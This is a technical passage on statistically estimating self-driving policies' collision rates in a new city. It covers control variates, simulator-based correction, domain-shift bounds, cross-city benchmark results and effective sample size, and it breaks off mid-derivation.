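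A real pilot may not be a random sample, since an operator has good reason to start on easier roads. Suppose left turns make up 10 percent of the pilot scenarios but 20 percent of the target, and the collision rate on left turns is 0.030 instead of the predicted 0.020. The rectifier averages 0.001, half the true gap. Weighting the pilot scenarios to match the target's mix fixes this, but only for scenario types that the pilot includes.

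Another problem is that when the specialist on board takes over before a collision, this prevents the outcome that the operator wanted to count. The operator must then simulate what the policy would have done next, and any error in that simulation enters the correction.

Simulators can underestimate or overestimate a policy's performance. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system that builds simulated scenes for testing robot arms, reports that three policies stacked dishes successfully in 100, 100 and 40 percent of real trials, but in 34, 64 and 0 percent of simulated ones. *DreamFAR* (2026) found that its learned simulator generally overestimated performance.

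An operator can also adjust the simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) changes how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often drivers make it. An operator could do this for a new city using crash records, without test drives. But this adjustment doesn't correct mistakes in how the simulator represents the policy's own sensors and vehicle.

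### Control variates and the optimal coefficient

The control-variate estimator multiplies the prediction by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\hat R_{\text{CV}}=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\beta f(x_i)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the average of the test outcomes, and with $\beta=1$ it is the prediction-powered estimator. Any fixed value leaves it unbiased, because the two terms in $f$ cancel on average. Its variance is

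$$\frac1n\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\big]+\frac{\beta^2}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best coefficient, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$\beta^*=\frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{CV}})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

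Here $\rho$ is the correlation between prediction and outcome across target scenarios. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for tests of robots and driving policies. Unlimited predictions would remove a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance, so a moderate correlation helps only a little.

| Correlation | Variance removed, unlimited predictions | Variance removed, as many predictions as tests | Tests as precise as 1,000 without predictions (unlimited predictions) |
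|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 990 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 8% | 840 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 25% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 41% | 190 |

For collisions, the first row is realistic if the prediction uses only the scenario type. Even if the prediction used the exact collision probability of each type in the example, the correlation would be 0.10.

A simulator could do better by predicting which individual scenarios end in a collision. If its overall collision rate is right, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is roughly the share of real collisions that it reproduces in the same scenarios. It would have to reproduce about 70% of them to halve the variance, which is hard when the outcome depends on what other drivers do after the scenario begins.

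The coefficient matters when a simulator predicts too many collisions. Suppose it reproduces half of the real collisions but predicts three times as many overall as really occur. With unlimited predictions, using $\beta=1$ would triple the variance compared with ignoring the simulator, while the best coefficient, about one sixth, would reduce it by 8 percent. But the operator has to estimate that coefficient, usually from the test outcomes. If the tests produce no collisions, the estimated covariance is zero, which makes both the coefficient and the forecast zero.

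Badithela and colleagues warn that estimated variances can also cause control-variate confidence intervals to miss the true value too often in small samples. In their experiments, adding simulations could make the intervals miss it more often.

How much a simulator reduces the variance of the estimate for one policy depends on how well simulated and real results correlate across scenarios. *SimFoundry* reports a correlation of 0.88 for stacking dishes, but calculates it from the average success rates of three policies. This suggests that the simulator can rank policies, but doesn't show how much it would reduce the variance for any one of them.

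### Gains in driving and robot tests

The largest gain in *Sim2Val* came from simulations that closely followed real drives. Each simulation replayed two seconds of a recorded drive and then let the same policy drive for eight seconds. *Sim2Val* used 138 pairs of real and simulated intersection events, plus 781 events that were only simulated. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 percent. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real events. The distance to the nearest vehicle varies from one event to the next, whereas the number of collisions is nearly always zero.

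The gains were smaller when they used open-loop results to predict closed-loop ones on nuPlan. At intersections, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results was 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second. They also trained a small neural network to predict the closed-loop result from the open-loop measures and scene features. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra open-loop samples, the direct method reduced the variance by up to 22 percent and the network by up to 35 percent.

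*Sim2Val* also tested one collision measure, whether the policy avoided at-fault collisions near several other vehicles. The correlation was low at first, and training raised it substantially. But both results came from simulation, and the policy was a simple rule-based planner, so the experiment doesn't show how well simulated collisions predict real ones.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on 60 objects at a time, with up to 700 more in simulation. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. The formula above would give a reduction of nearly half, but their method fixes the coefficient at 1 and uses more cautious intervals that are valid at any sample size. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help.

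### X4Val and driving in a new country

These studies pair each real test with a simulation of the same scenario or a close match. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this pairing by training a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome from a description of the scenario. The surrogate can learn from data from other cities, older policies or simulators.

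The method first turns each scenario into a list of numbers. In the driving tests, the list contains 768 numbers that an image-recognition network computes from the front camera, plus the vehicle's velocity and acceleration. The surrogate learns from results in other domains and then from part of the target tests. Its predictions serve as $f$ in the prediction-powered estimator, with cross-fitting.

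Results from other domains affect the estimate only through the surrogate. If they are misleading, they make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The surrogate is therefore trained to minimise the variance of the estimate instead of the squared prediction error. A constant error in the surrogate does no harm, because the correction removes it completely.

The two driving studies used a lightweight motion planner.

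| | Limited testing in Germany | New version of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Open-loop displacement error after 3 seconds | Closed-loop displacement error after 3 seconds |
| Target tests | Several sample sizes, including 10,515 clips | 200 |
| Target scenarios without outcomes | 86,848 | 257 |
| Other data | Earlier results from the United States | 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions |
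| Variance removed | 15–20% | 38.4% |

#### Limited testing in Germany

The planner had trained on clips from the United States. Its displacement error is the distance between where it planned to be after three seconds and where the recorded car was. X4Val's estimate had 15 to 20 percent less variance than the average of the German tests alone, which makes its confidence interval about 8 to 11 percent narrower. By the formula above, the surrogate's correlation with the outcome was between about 0.4 and 0.5.

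X4Val did consistently better than three alternatives. The first trained the surrogate only on German tests. The second trained it on American results and 5 percent of the German tests, which then could not be used in the correction. The third was X4Val with the ordinary squared-error objective.

The planner never drove in Germany. Computing an open-loop error requires only a recording and a plan, so the researchers could in principle have done it for the other 86,848 clips. They withheld those outcomes to imitate expensive testing. Comparing the estimates with the average over all the clips would have directly tested how accurate the estimates were, but the paper reports only reductions in variance.

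#### A new version with few closed-loop tests

The second study used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. The outcome was the distance from the recorded path three seconds after the policy took control. The control variate was the open-loop displacement error, which takes much less computation, and the surrogate was also trained on data from the five earlier versions.

The predictive signals already had a correlation of about 0.83 with the outcome. At that correlation, with 200 tests and 257 other scenarios, the formula gives a 39 percent reduction, close to the 38.4 percent that X4Val achieved. Even perfect predictions would have given a reduction of only 56 percent, because 257 scenarios are too few to estimate the average prediction precisely.

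The simpler method that trained on a small part of the new version's tests removed about 34 percent, so the older versions and cross-fitting together added about four percentage points. The coefficient also matters, because with $\beta$ fixed at 1, the simpler method's variance was 2.8 times that of using the 200 tests alone.

Both outcomes are displacement errors, not collisions. A policy that stops early for a pedestrian can have a large displacement error without colliding, and displacement is easier to predict because it varies in nearly every scenario. So neither result shows how much X4Val would help with a collision rate. The variance also fell for one yes-or-no outcome in the paper, whether a robot arm stacked two blocks. But that test had 100 real attempts at a task the robot had learned, and success there is presumably far more common than a collision on the road.

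### Correcting a simulator with another driver's recordings

*Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes an earlier method that avoids running the policy in the target domain. It combines a simulator with real recordings of a different controller, which for a new city could be human drivers. The method assumes that drives start the same way in simulation and reality, but allows the effects of the policy's actions to differ between the two.

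Marginalised importance sampling puts a weight on each time step instead of on the whole drive, so it doesn't multiply together a factor for every decision. Let $d_{\text{real}}(s,a)$ be how often the policy would be in situation $s$ and take action $a$ in reality. Let $d_{\text{sim}}$ be the same frequency in the simulator, and $d_{\text{log}}$ the frequency in the recordings. Katdare and colleagues split the weight into two factors:

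$$\frac{d_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}=\frac{d_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}.$$

The first factor can be large because the policy and the recorded driver behave differently. But the operator has samples from both distributions and can estimate their ratio directly, as it does for scenario weights.

The second factor is harder, because there are no samples of the policy driving in reality. It should be close to 1 if the simulator is good. To estimate it, the method uses a balance condition: the policy must be in each situation as often as it starts there or arrives there from another. The recordings contain real transitions between situations, and the first factor reweights them to match the policy's simulated behaviour. The method then chooses the second factor that comes closest to satisfying the condition, and uses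 it to weight the simulated outcomes:

$$\hat R_{\text{real}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}\;r(s,a)\right],$$

where $r$ is the outcome of a time step, such as 1 for a collision. The published version also gives later steps less weight.

Katdare and colleagues tested this correction on four standard control problems, with an altered copy of each simulator standing in for reality. In one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the altered copy had stronger gravity. The unaltered simulator typically mispredicted performance by 9 to 45 percent, and the correction reduced the error in all four problems. They also tested the correction on a real robotic arm, using recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. It reduced the mean squared error by about 60 percent compared with the simulator alone. Methods that used only the recordings had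 about three times the error of the simulator alone.

None of these tests involved driving. Accuracy also fell as the gap between the simulator and "reality" grew, and the decline became significant once the gap passed 60 percent.

The greatest obstacle to estimating collision rates from recorded human driving is that the recordings contain too few of the errors that cause collisions. For example, human drivers seldom brake too late in front of a tram, so their recordings contain little about what happens when the policy does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that off-policy evaluation can help choose between policies but can't validate behaviour that the recorded data do not support.

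No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply this two-factor split to driving. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) covers marginalised importance sampling, but for evaluation without a separate simulator. The closest successor that *X4Val* discusses is PERRY (Mandyam et al., 2025), which adds auxiliary data to prediction-powered inference. X4Val instead treats the policy as a black box, because such methods often need action probabilities and transition models that may not be available for a complete driving system.

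### What 1,000 target scenarios reveal in the example

Suppose the operator tests the policy in 1,000 target scenarios with exactly the target's mix of scenario types, including 200 left turns, and predicts each outcome from the source collision rate for that type. If the source rates still apply, the operator should expect 4 left-turn collisions and 5.45 collisions in total. If the left-turn rate is 0.030 and the other rates are unchanged, the operator should expect 6 left-turn collisions and 7.45 in total.

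The predictions turn out to add nothing here. They average 0.00545 over the target, and they also average 0.00545 over the tested scenarios, so the two cancel. If the tests produce $C$ collisions, the prediction-powered estimate is

$$0.00545+\frac{C-5.45}{1{,}000}=\frac{C}{1{,}000},$$

which is the collision rate in the tests.

The test also distinguishes poorly between the two left-turn rates. The table gives the probability of each result, assuming the 200 left turns are independent.

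| Left-turn collisions | If the rate is 0.020 | If the rate is 0.030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 24% | 6% |
| 3–5 | 55% | 38% |
| 6–7 | 16% | 30% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 25% |

Exactly six collisions would be only 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. An operator who had considered the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of 61 percent. If the operator required at least eight collisions before concluding that the rate had risen, it would be wrong 5 percent of the time when the rate had not changed, and would miss a real increase three times out of four. Detecting the increase four times out of five would take about 1,400 left turns, or 7,000 target scenarios.

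This calculation treats the source rate of 0.020 as exact, although it comes from only ten collisions and has a standard error of 0.006. Even if the operator knew the target rate was exactly 0.030, the difference from the source would be significant in the same 5 percent test only about half the time.

Correcting the forecast can therefore make it less accurate even when outcomes have changed. If the left-turn rate is 0.030, the uncorrected forecast is 0.0020 too low on average, and its root-mean-square error is about 0.0024. The corrected forecast has no bias, but its root-mean-square error is about 0.0027. It becomes more accurate than the uncorrected forecast only after about 1,250 tests. The operator could take a weighted average of the two, but the best weights depend on how much outcomes have changed, which the operator doesn't know.

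Near misses are more common than collisions but may still be too few to establish enough confidence in a simulator. In a worked example, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) supposes 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The resulting confidence in the simulator is 0.83, short of the required 0.95.

Choosing the test scenarios helps more. If all 1,000 were left turns, the operator would expect 20 collisions at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, and could detect the increase about two times in three. It would then multiply the measured change by the 20 percent share of left turns in the target. However, it would learn nothing about changes in car-following or cut-ins, which make up the other 80 percent. Badithela and colleagues and *X4Val* both propose, as future work, directing tests towards the most informative scenarios.

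## Unseen scenario types and changed outcomes

Reweighting cannot recover two of the four parts of the target rate derived earlier: collisions in scenario types that the source lacks, and changes in the collision rate of scenarios with the same description. An operator with no target outcomes, or too few to be informative, can still work out how wrong a reweighted forecast might be by putting limits on both parts, but only by making assumptions about driving it has not observed.

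How the operator describes scenarios can determine which of the two problems it has. Suppose it tested the policy in Boston and plans to deploy it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. If $x$ records the side of the road, the source contains no scenarios like those in the target. If $x$ instead records a "turn across oncoming traffic", which is a left turn in Boston and a right turn in Singapore, the two cities' scenarios overlap, but the operator has to assume that the policy is equally good at both turns.

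### Bounds for scenario types absent from the source

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of target scenarios that belong to unseen types, $R_{\text{seen}}$ the collision rate of the other target scenarios, and $M$ an upper limit on the collision rate of the unseen types. Then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{seen}}\;\le\;R_Q\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{seen}}+\varepsilon M.$$

Suppose 5 percent of target scenarios are of an unseen type and the rest average 0.00545 collisions per scenario. With no further knowledge, $M$ is 1, and the target rate lies between 0.0052 and 0.0552. If the operator can justify an $M$ of 0.05 collisions per unseen scenario, the top of the range falls to 0.0077. The plain weighted estimate equals the bottom of the range because it counts no collisions in the unseen scenarios.

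The width of the range is $\varepsilon M$, and more source driving does not reduce it. The width is no larger than the example's standard error of 0.0014 only if unseen types make up at most 0.14 percent of the target when $M$ is 1, or 2.8 percent when $M$ is 0.05.

The operator also has to estimate $\varepsilon$. If a scenario type appears in none of 2,000 target recordings, it could still make up about 0.15 percent of the target. If $M$ is 1, that type could add 0.0015 to the collision rate, more than a quarter of the forecast.

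A type can also be missing from the source record by chance. One that makes up 1 in 10,000 source scenarios has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a record of 10,000. Overlap holds in principle, but the operator has no outcomes to weight for that type and has to treat it as unseen.

The hardest part is justifying $M$. Basing it on the most similar type in the source is risky, because a policy can fail badly at a scenario that looks only slightly unfamiliar to a person. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving policies in the CARLA simulator on scenario types that the standard version of CARLA does not include. In one of them, a few pedestrians walk along the policy's lane. The policy SimLingo collided on 87 percent of these routes, despite a near-perfect score on the matching familiar routes. An assumed limit of 0.05 would have been too low by a factor of 17.

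These scenarios show that a limit far below 1 needs its own evidence, for example from a closed track. They were meant to be difficult, so they don't indicate what is typical of a new city. The operator can also reduce $\varepsilon$ by keeping its vehicles away from unseen scenarios, such as streets with trams. The forecast then applies only to the remaining streets.

### Sensitivity bounds for changed outcomes

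Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a result would change if one of its assumptions failed by a stated amount. Here the assumption is conditional invariance. Suppose the collision rate for any description differs between the domains by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{m_P(x)}{\Gamma}\;\le\;m_Q(x)\;\le\;\Gamma\,m_P(x).$$

Averaging over the target scenarios gives the same limits for the forecast. If $R$ is the correctly reweighted rate and the source contains every target type, then $R/\Gamma\le R_Q\le\Gamma R$. With $\Gamma=1.5$, the example's rate of 0.00545 becomes a range from 0.0036 to 0.0082.

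The range is narrower if the operator has reason to think that only some scenario types have changed. If only left turns could differ, the same factor gives a range of 0.0041 to 0.0075.

The operator can also start from the highest collision rate it would accept and calculate how much more dangerous the scenarios would have to become to reach it. If that limit is 0.010, the forecast reaches it when every scenario type becomes 1.8 times as dangerous, or when left turns alone become 2.1 times as dangerous. It is often easier to judge whether such increases are plausible than to judge the value of $\Gamma$.

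When the worry is an unrecorded cause $u$, such as the speed of oncoming traffic, the operator can reason about traffic instead of collisions. Suppose that scenarios with the same $x$ and $u$ have the same collision rate $m(x,u)$ in both domains, and that every value of $u$ in the target also occurs in the source. Then

$$m_Q(x)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(u\mid x)}{p(u\mid x)}\;m(x,u)\;\Big|\;x\right].$$

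If the ratio inside the brackets always lies between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, the collision rate for that description changes by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. In the earlier example, the share of left turns that cross slow traffic halved, so $\Lambda=2$. The bound therefore allows the left-turn rate to reach 0.040, but it rose only to 0.026. The bound is loose because it allows for a cause that accounts for every collision.

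The operator can combine the limits for both problems:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{seen}}}{\Gamma}\;\le\;R_Q\;\le\;\Gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{seen}}+\varepsilon M,$$

where $R_{\text{seen}}$ is now the reweighted forecast for the types that the source contains. With 5 percent unseen scenarios, $M=0.05$ and $\Gamma=1.5$, the range is 0.0035 to 0.0103. Sampling error comes on top of that.

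### The Ben-David bound

A well-known result in machine learning seems to avoid having to choose $\Gamma$. Ben-David and colleagues derived a limit on how often a classifier errs in a new domain. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, use a later version to decide how to train vehicle-detecting networks in CARLA for use on real streets. For a classifier $h$ from a set of classifiers $\mathcal H$, the bound has the form

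$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_P(h)+D+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(h')+\mathrm{err}_Q(h')\big].$$

In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference between the two domains in how often $h$ disagrees with another classifier in the set. Estimating $D$ requires no labels, because we can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the joint error, the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve across both domains.

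The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. In the target, $h$ is wrong at most as often as $h^*$ is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree at most $D$ more often in the target than in the source.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_P(h^*)$ of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound.

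The joint error $\lambda^*$ includes the error of $h^*$ in the target, so the operator cannot calculate $\lambda^*$ without target labels. If two cities produce identical recordings but different outcomes, the first two terms of the bound are the same for both, so the whole effect of the changed outcomes is in $\lambda^*$.

Acuna and colleagues note that one major group of adaptation methods assumes this term is negligible. That assumption is more reasonable for them than for most, because they control the simulator and can place its vehicles so that the labels are distributed more like those on real streets. An operator with an existing test record cannot do this.

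For collisions, the bound is also circular. Let $h$ predict "no collision" for every scenario, so that its error in each domain is the collision rate. If every scenario has a collision probability below one half in both domains, no other classifier does better, so $\lambda^*=R_P+R_Q$. The bound becomes

$$R_Q\;\le\;2R_P+D+R_Q,$$

which is true whatever the target rate is. In the three-type example, $D$ is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.309, for a true rate of 0.00545.

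Acuna and colleagues also quote a lower bound from Zhao and colleagues on the total error of methods that learn a description on which the two domains look alike. If a label is more common in one domain than in the other, making the descriptions more alike raises this minimum error. For the example's two collision rates, the minimum is at most about 0.0002, too small to matter. But a description on which two cities look identical makes every weight 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

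### Gaps measured between cities

Theory does not determine $\Gamma$, so an operator has to look at how much driving policies' results have changed between places. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a camera-based planner on recordings from either Boston or Singapore, then tested it on both cities without further training. The table shows how often the planned path for the next three seconds ran into another road user.

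| Trained in | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.32% | 6.19% |
| Singapore | 0.62% | 0.58% |

The Boston-trained planner's collision rate was 19 times higher in Singapore than in Boston. The Singapore-trained planner did about equally well in both cities, so Singapore does not seem to be that much harder in itself.

The study does not separate the effect of a changed scenario mix from that of changed outcomes, but the gap is so large that the mix alone is unlikely to explain it. If only the mix had changed, the Singapore scenarios would have to be of kinds in which the planner collides, on average, at 19 times its overall Boston rate. Such scenarios can make up at most about 5 percent of the Boston test, because a larger share would push the overall rate there above 0.32 percent. The planner's average distance from the human driver's path also grew from 0.6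 to 5.9 metres, which suggests that it failed at ordinary driving too.

Naeinian and colleagues tested 19 versions of a Boston-trained planner, varying the part that processes images. Depending on the version, the collision rate in Singapore was between 0.75 and 19 times the rate in Boston. Weights based on roads and traffic would be the same for all 19 versions, so they could not explain the differences between them. The version with the lowest ratio had first been trained on unlabelled images from nuScenes, the dataset used for both tests. Those images may have included Singapore's streets, since nuScenes covers both cities. Some of the spread is probably noise, because each version had only one training run and the test recordings cover less than half an hour per city. All these results are open-loop.

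Driving on the left does not always cause such a collapse. Four of the five training sources in *TerraZero* contained only right-hand traffic, yet Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, had the highest average safety score of any target. These policies received the positions of lanes and vehicles instead of camera images, and they learned by driving in simulation instead of copying human drivers. Either difference could explain the result.

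Safety scores in *TerraZero* vary far more with the target than with the training source. Average scores ranged from 0.544 for policies tested in Las Vegas to 0.833 for those tested in Singapore. Unfamiliarity can't explain the low scores in Las Vegas, because even the policy trained only on that city scored about as badly there as the others. But without reweighting, we can't tell from the scores whether Las Vegas had more of the difficult scenarios or the policies did worse in the same ones. Each policy was also tested on only about 100 scenarios per target, with other road users replaying their recorded paths.

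#### Planners in four German cities and San Francisco

A city that is hard for one policy can be comparatively easy for another. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted drone recordings of traffic in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 closed-loop simulated scenarios. They tested five planners built for nuPlan, whose recordings come from other American cities and Singapore. The planners receive the positions of road users directly, so the results don't depend on how each city looks on camera.

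The scores below combine safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simulations, other road users replay their recorded paths, except in the last column, where simulated drivers control the other vehicles and react to the planner.

| Planner | Score, nuPlan cities | Score, new cities | At-fault collisions in new cities, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions in new cities, reactive traffic |
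|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 10.8% | 15.6% |

In replayed traffic, the Diffusion Planner had its best score in Sindelfingen, where PDM-Closed and PLUTO had their worst. Which cities were hard was more consistent across the policies in *TerraZero*, possibly because they shared a design and a training method. An operator using another policy's results in the new city should therefore look for a policy similar to its own.

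A fall in the score is also a poor measure of a rise in collisions. PDM-Closed and CaRL collided equally often in replayed traffic, but PDM-Closed scored 24 points lower, largely because it made much less progress. The paper reports separate collision rates only for the new cities, so we cannot compute how much they changed.

The score comparison also cannot show whether the scenario mix or the outcomes changed. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of road layout, traffic density and local driving habits to future work. The scenarios are not a representative sample of each city, since the conversion discarded recordings in which the original driver appeared to collide or made too little progress. The minimum time to collision was also 0.5 seconds in the new cities instead of 1.0, because the usual limits penalised ordinary human driving there, lowering the recorded human drivers'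 score from about 90 to 65. The looser limits would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

Yang and colleagues used nuScenes data from Boston and Singapore to test whether results from one city predict those in another. Before looking at the Singapore results, they predicted that more than 70 percent of 15 measurements would stay within the 95 percent intervals computed from 88 Boston frames. Only 60 percent did. Sampling noise explains part of the shortfall, since with 148 Singapore frames we would expect only about 88 percent to stay within the intervals even if nothing had really changed. The ranking of policies by how far they planned to drive was similar in both cities, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A comparison between policies may therefore hold in another city even when the measurements themselves change, although this test was open-loop and included only five policies.

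### Comparisons that hold the scenario fixed

To isolate changed outcomes, a study has to change only one thing about the scenarios. The last two columns of the *Shift & Drift* table use the same maps, starting positions and planners, and differ only in the behaviour of other drivers. When reactive vehicles replaced recorded ones, CaRL's collision rate rose by a factor of 1.45 and the Diffusion Planner's by 1.33, while PDM-Closed's fell by 8 percent.

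Reweighting the scenarios could not have predicted these changes, because every weight is 1. The changes are also a rough guide to $\Gamma$ when local driving habits differ, although the two kinds of simulated traffic may differ by more or less than drivers in two real cities do.

*Fail2Drive* instead changes the scenario's appearance, layout or required behaviour. It has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, and the two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic apart from one planned change. Across seven learned policies, the success rate was on average 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97.0 percent of the original routes and 95.3 percent of the changed ones, so the changed routes were still feasible.

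The average covers kinds of change with very different effects. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate and driving quality into one score for the four policies that drove reliably on the original routes. This score fell by 54 percent when the policy needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping for a completely blocked road, by 34 percent when it had to steer around something that looked different, and by 7 percent when it had to slow down or stop for something that looked different.

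Some of the failures came from details that an operator would probably leave out of $x$. PlanT 2.0, which received the exact position of every object, scored 100 on the standard roadworks but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. If $x$ records only "roadworks in lane", the description is the same and the outcome has changed. If $x$ also records the cones, roadworks without cones are an unseen type. The pairs measure the harm either way, but they don't show which of the two bounds an operator should use.

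They also suggest that $\Gamma=1.5$ may be too optimistic for a good policy. PlanT 2.0 failed on 15 percent of the original routes and 42 percent of the changed ones, a factor of 2.8. Orion failed on 48 and 54 percent, a factor of 1.1. A policy that rarely fails on familiar routes can have a larger relative increase, and commercial policies collide far less often than any of these policies failed. However, *Fail2Drive* also counts failures other than collisions, and every changed route contains an unfamiliar element. Only some scenarios in a real city would, and the benchmark doesn't estimate how many.

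Sensor appearance can change a policy's plan even when the road and traffic stay the same. Yang and colleagues darkened recorded images to resemble night and compared each policy's plans before and after. DiffusionDrive's planned speed rose by 37 percent, and its planned path passed about 0.4 metres closer to a pedestrian. For all six policies, darkening the images moved the plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. The experiment measured plans rather than collisions, and the edited images are not real night scenes. But many scenario descriptions would not record the lighting, so weights based on them could not account for it.

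### What shift tests can and cannot detect

Before relying on a forecast, an operator can use unlabelled recordings alone to test whether the target domain differs from the source. The classifier two-sample test described earlier does this by training a classifier to predict which domain a scenario came from. Such tests compare $p(x)$ with $q(x)$, so they can detect a change in the scenario mix and help to find unseen types. For example, the operator can count the target scenarios that have no similar source scenario. Lu and colleagues excluded the regions containing such scenarios from their weights, but the share of target scenarios in those regions is a first estimate of $\varepsilon$.

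A change in outcomes does not alter $p(x)$ or $q(x)$, so these tests cannot detect it, even with more recordings or a better classifier.

Failing the test doesn't mean the forecast is wrong, either. In the three-type example, a classifier can easily distinguish the domains, but reweighting gives the right answer because conditional invariance holds. A test can also detect differences that don't affect collisions. It is more useful for showing that the source rate needs reweighting than for checking whether the reweighted rate is correct.

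The operator can still get some warning of changed outcomes from recordings of the new city by checking what other drivers did after each scenario began, which $x$ leaves out. For example, the recordings show how often oncoming drivers slowed to let someone turn. If drivers in the target city yield half as often as drivers in the source city in scenarios with the same description, conditional invariance is doubtful for that turn. The comparison works best when people drove the recording vehicle in both cities, because other drivers respond to how it moves.

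The operator can check sensor appearance by running the policy's object detection on the recordings and having people mark the pedestrians it missed. This requires no test drives or collisions. If the policy misses twice as many pedestrians as it does in the source domain, the operator has good reason to use a larger $\Gamma$. How much larger depends on how many of those misses would have led to a collision, which the recordings don't show.

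## Rare collisions and statistical uncertainty

The limits on unseen scenario types and changed outcomes do not include sampling error. The three-type example has 10,000 source scenarios but only 20 collisions, so its forecast of 0.00545 would be uncertain even if every assumption held. Weighting adds to the uncertainty because some collisions count for much more than others.

### Effective sample size

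The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted scenarios that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The table gives the sums that we need for the example.

| Scenario type | Weight | Scenarios | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | Collisions | Weighted collisions | Squared weights of collisions |
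|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 0.625 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,125 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Cut-in | 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Unprotected left turn | 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| All | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 17,125 | 20 | 54.5 | 185.6 |

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is $10{,}000^2/17{,}125$, or about 5,840. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) shows that the ratio $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. That value is the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight, so more driving in the same source does not improve the ratio.

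For collisions, 5,840 is far too optimistic. The formula comes from the survey statistician Kish, and *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. But in the example, left turns have both the largest weight and the highest collision rate. A sample of 5,840 target scenarios would be expected to contain about 32 collisions, which is more than the record contains.

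Applying the same formula to the collisions alone gives a better measure:

$$\frac{54.5^2}{185.6}\approx 16.$$

The 20 collisions therefore provide as much information as 16 equally weighted ones. At the target's collision rate, about 2,940 scenarios would produce 16 collisions, so 10,000 source scenarios give as precise an estimate of that rate as about 2,940 target scenarios would.

### Standard error and confidence interval

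When collisions are rare and independent, the number of collisions of each type roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The observed count $c_k$ is then also an estimate of the variance. Each collision of type $k$ adds $w_k/n$ to the forecast, so

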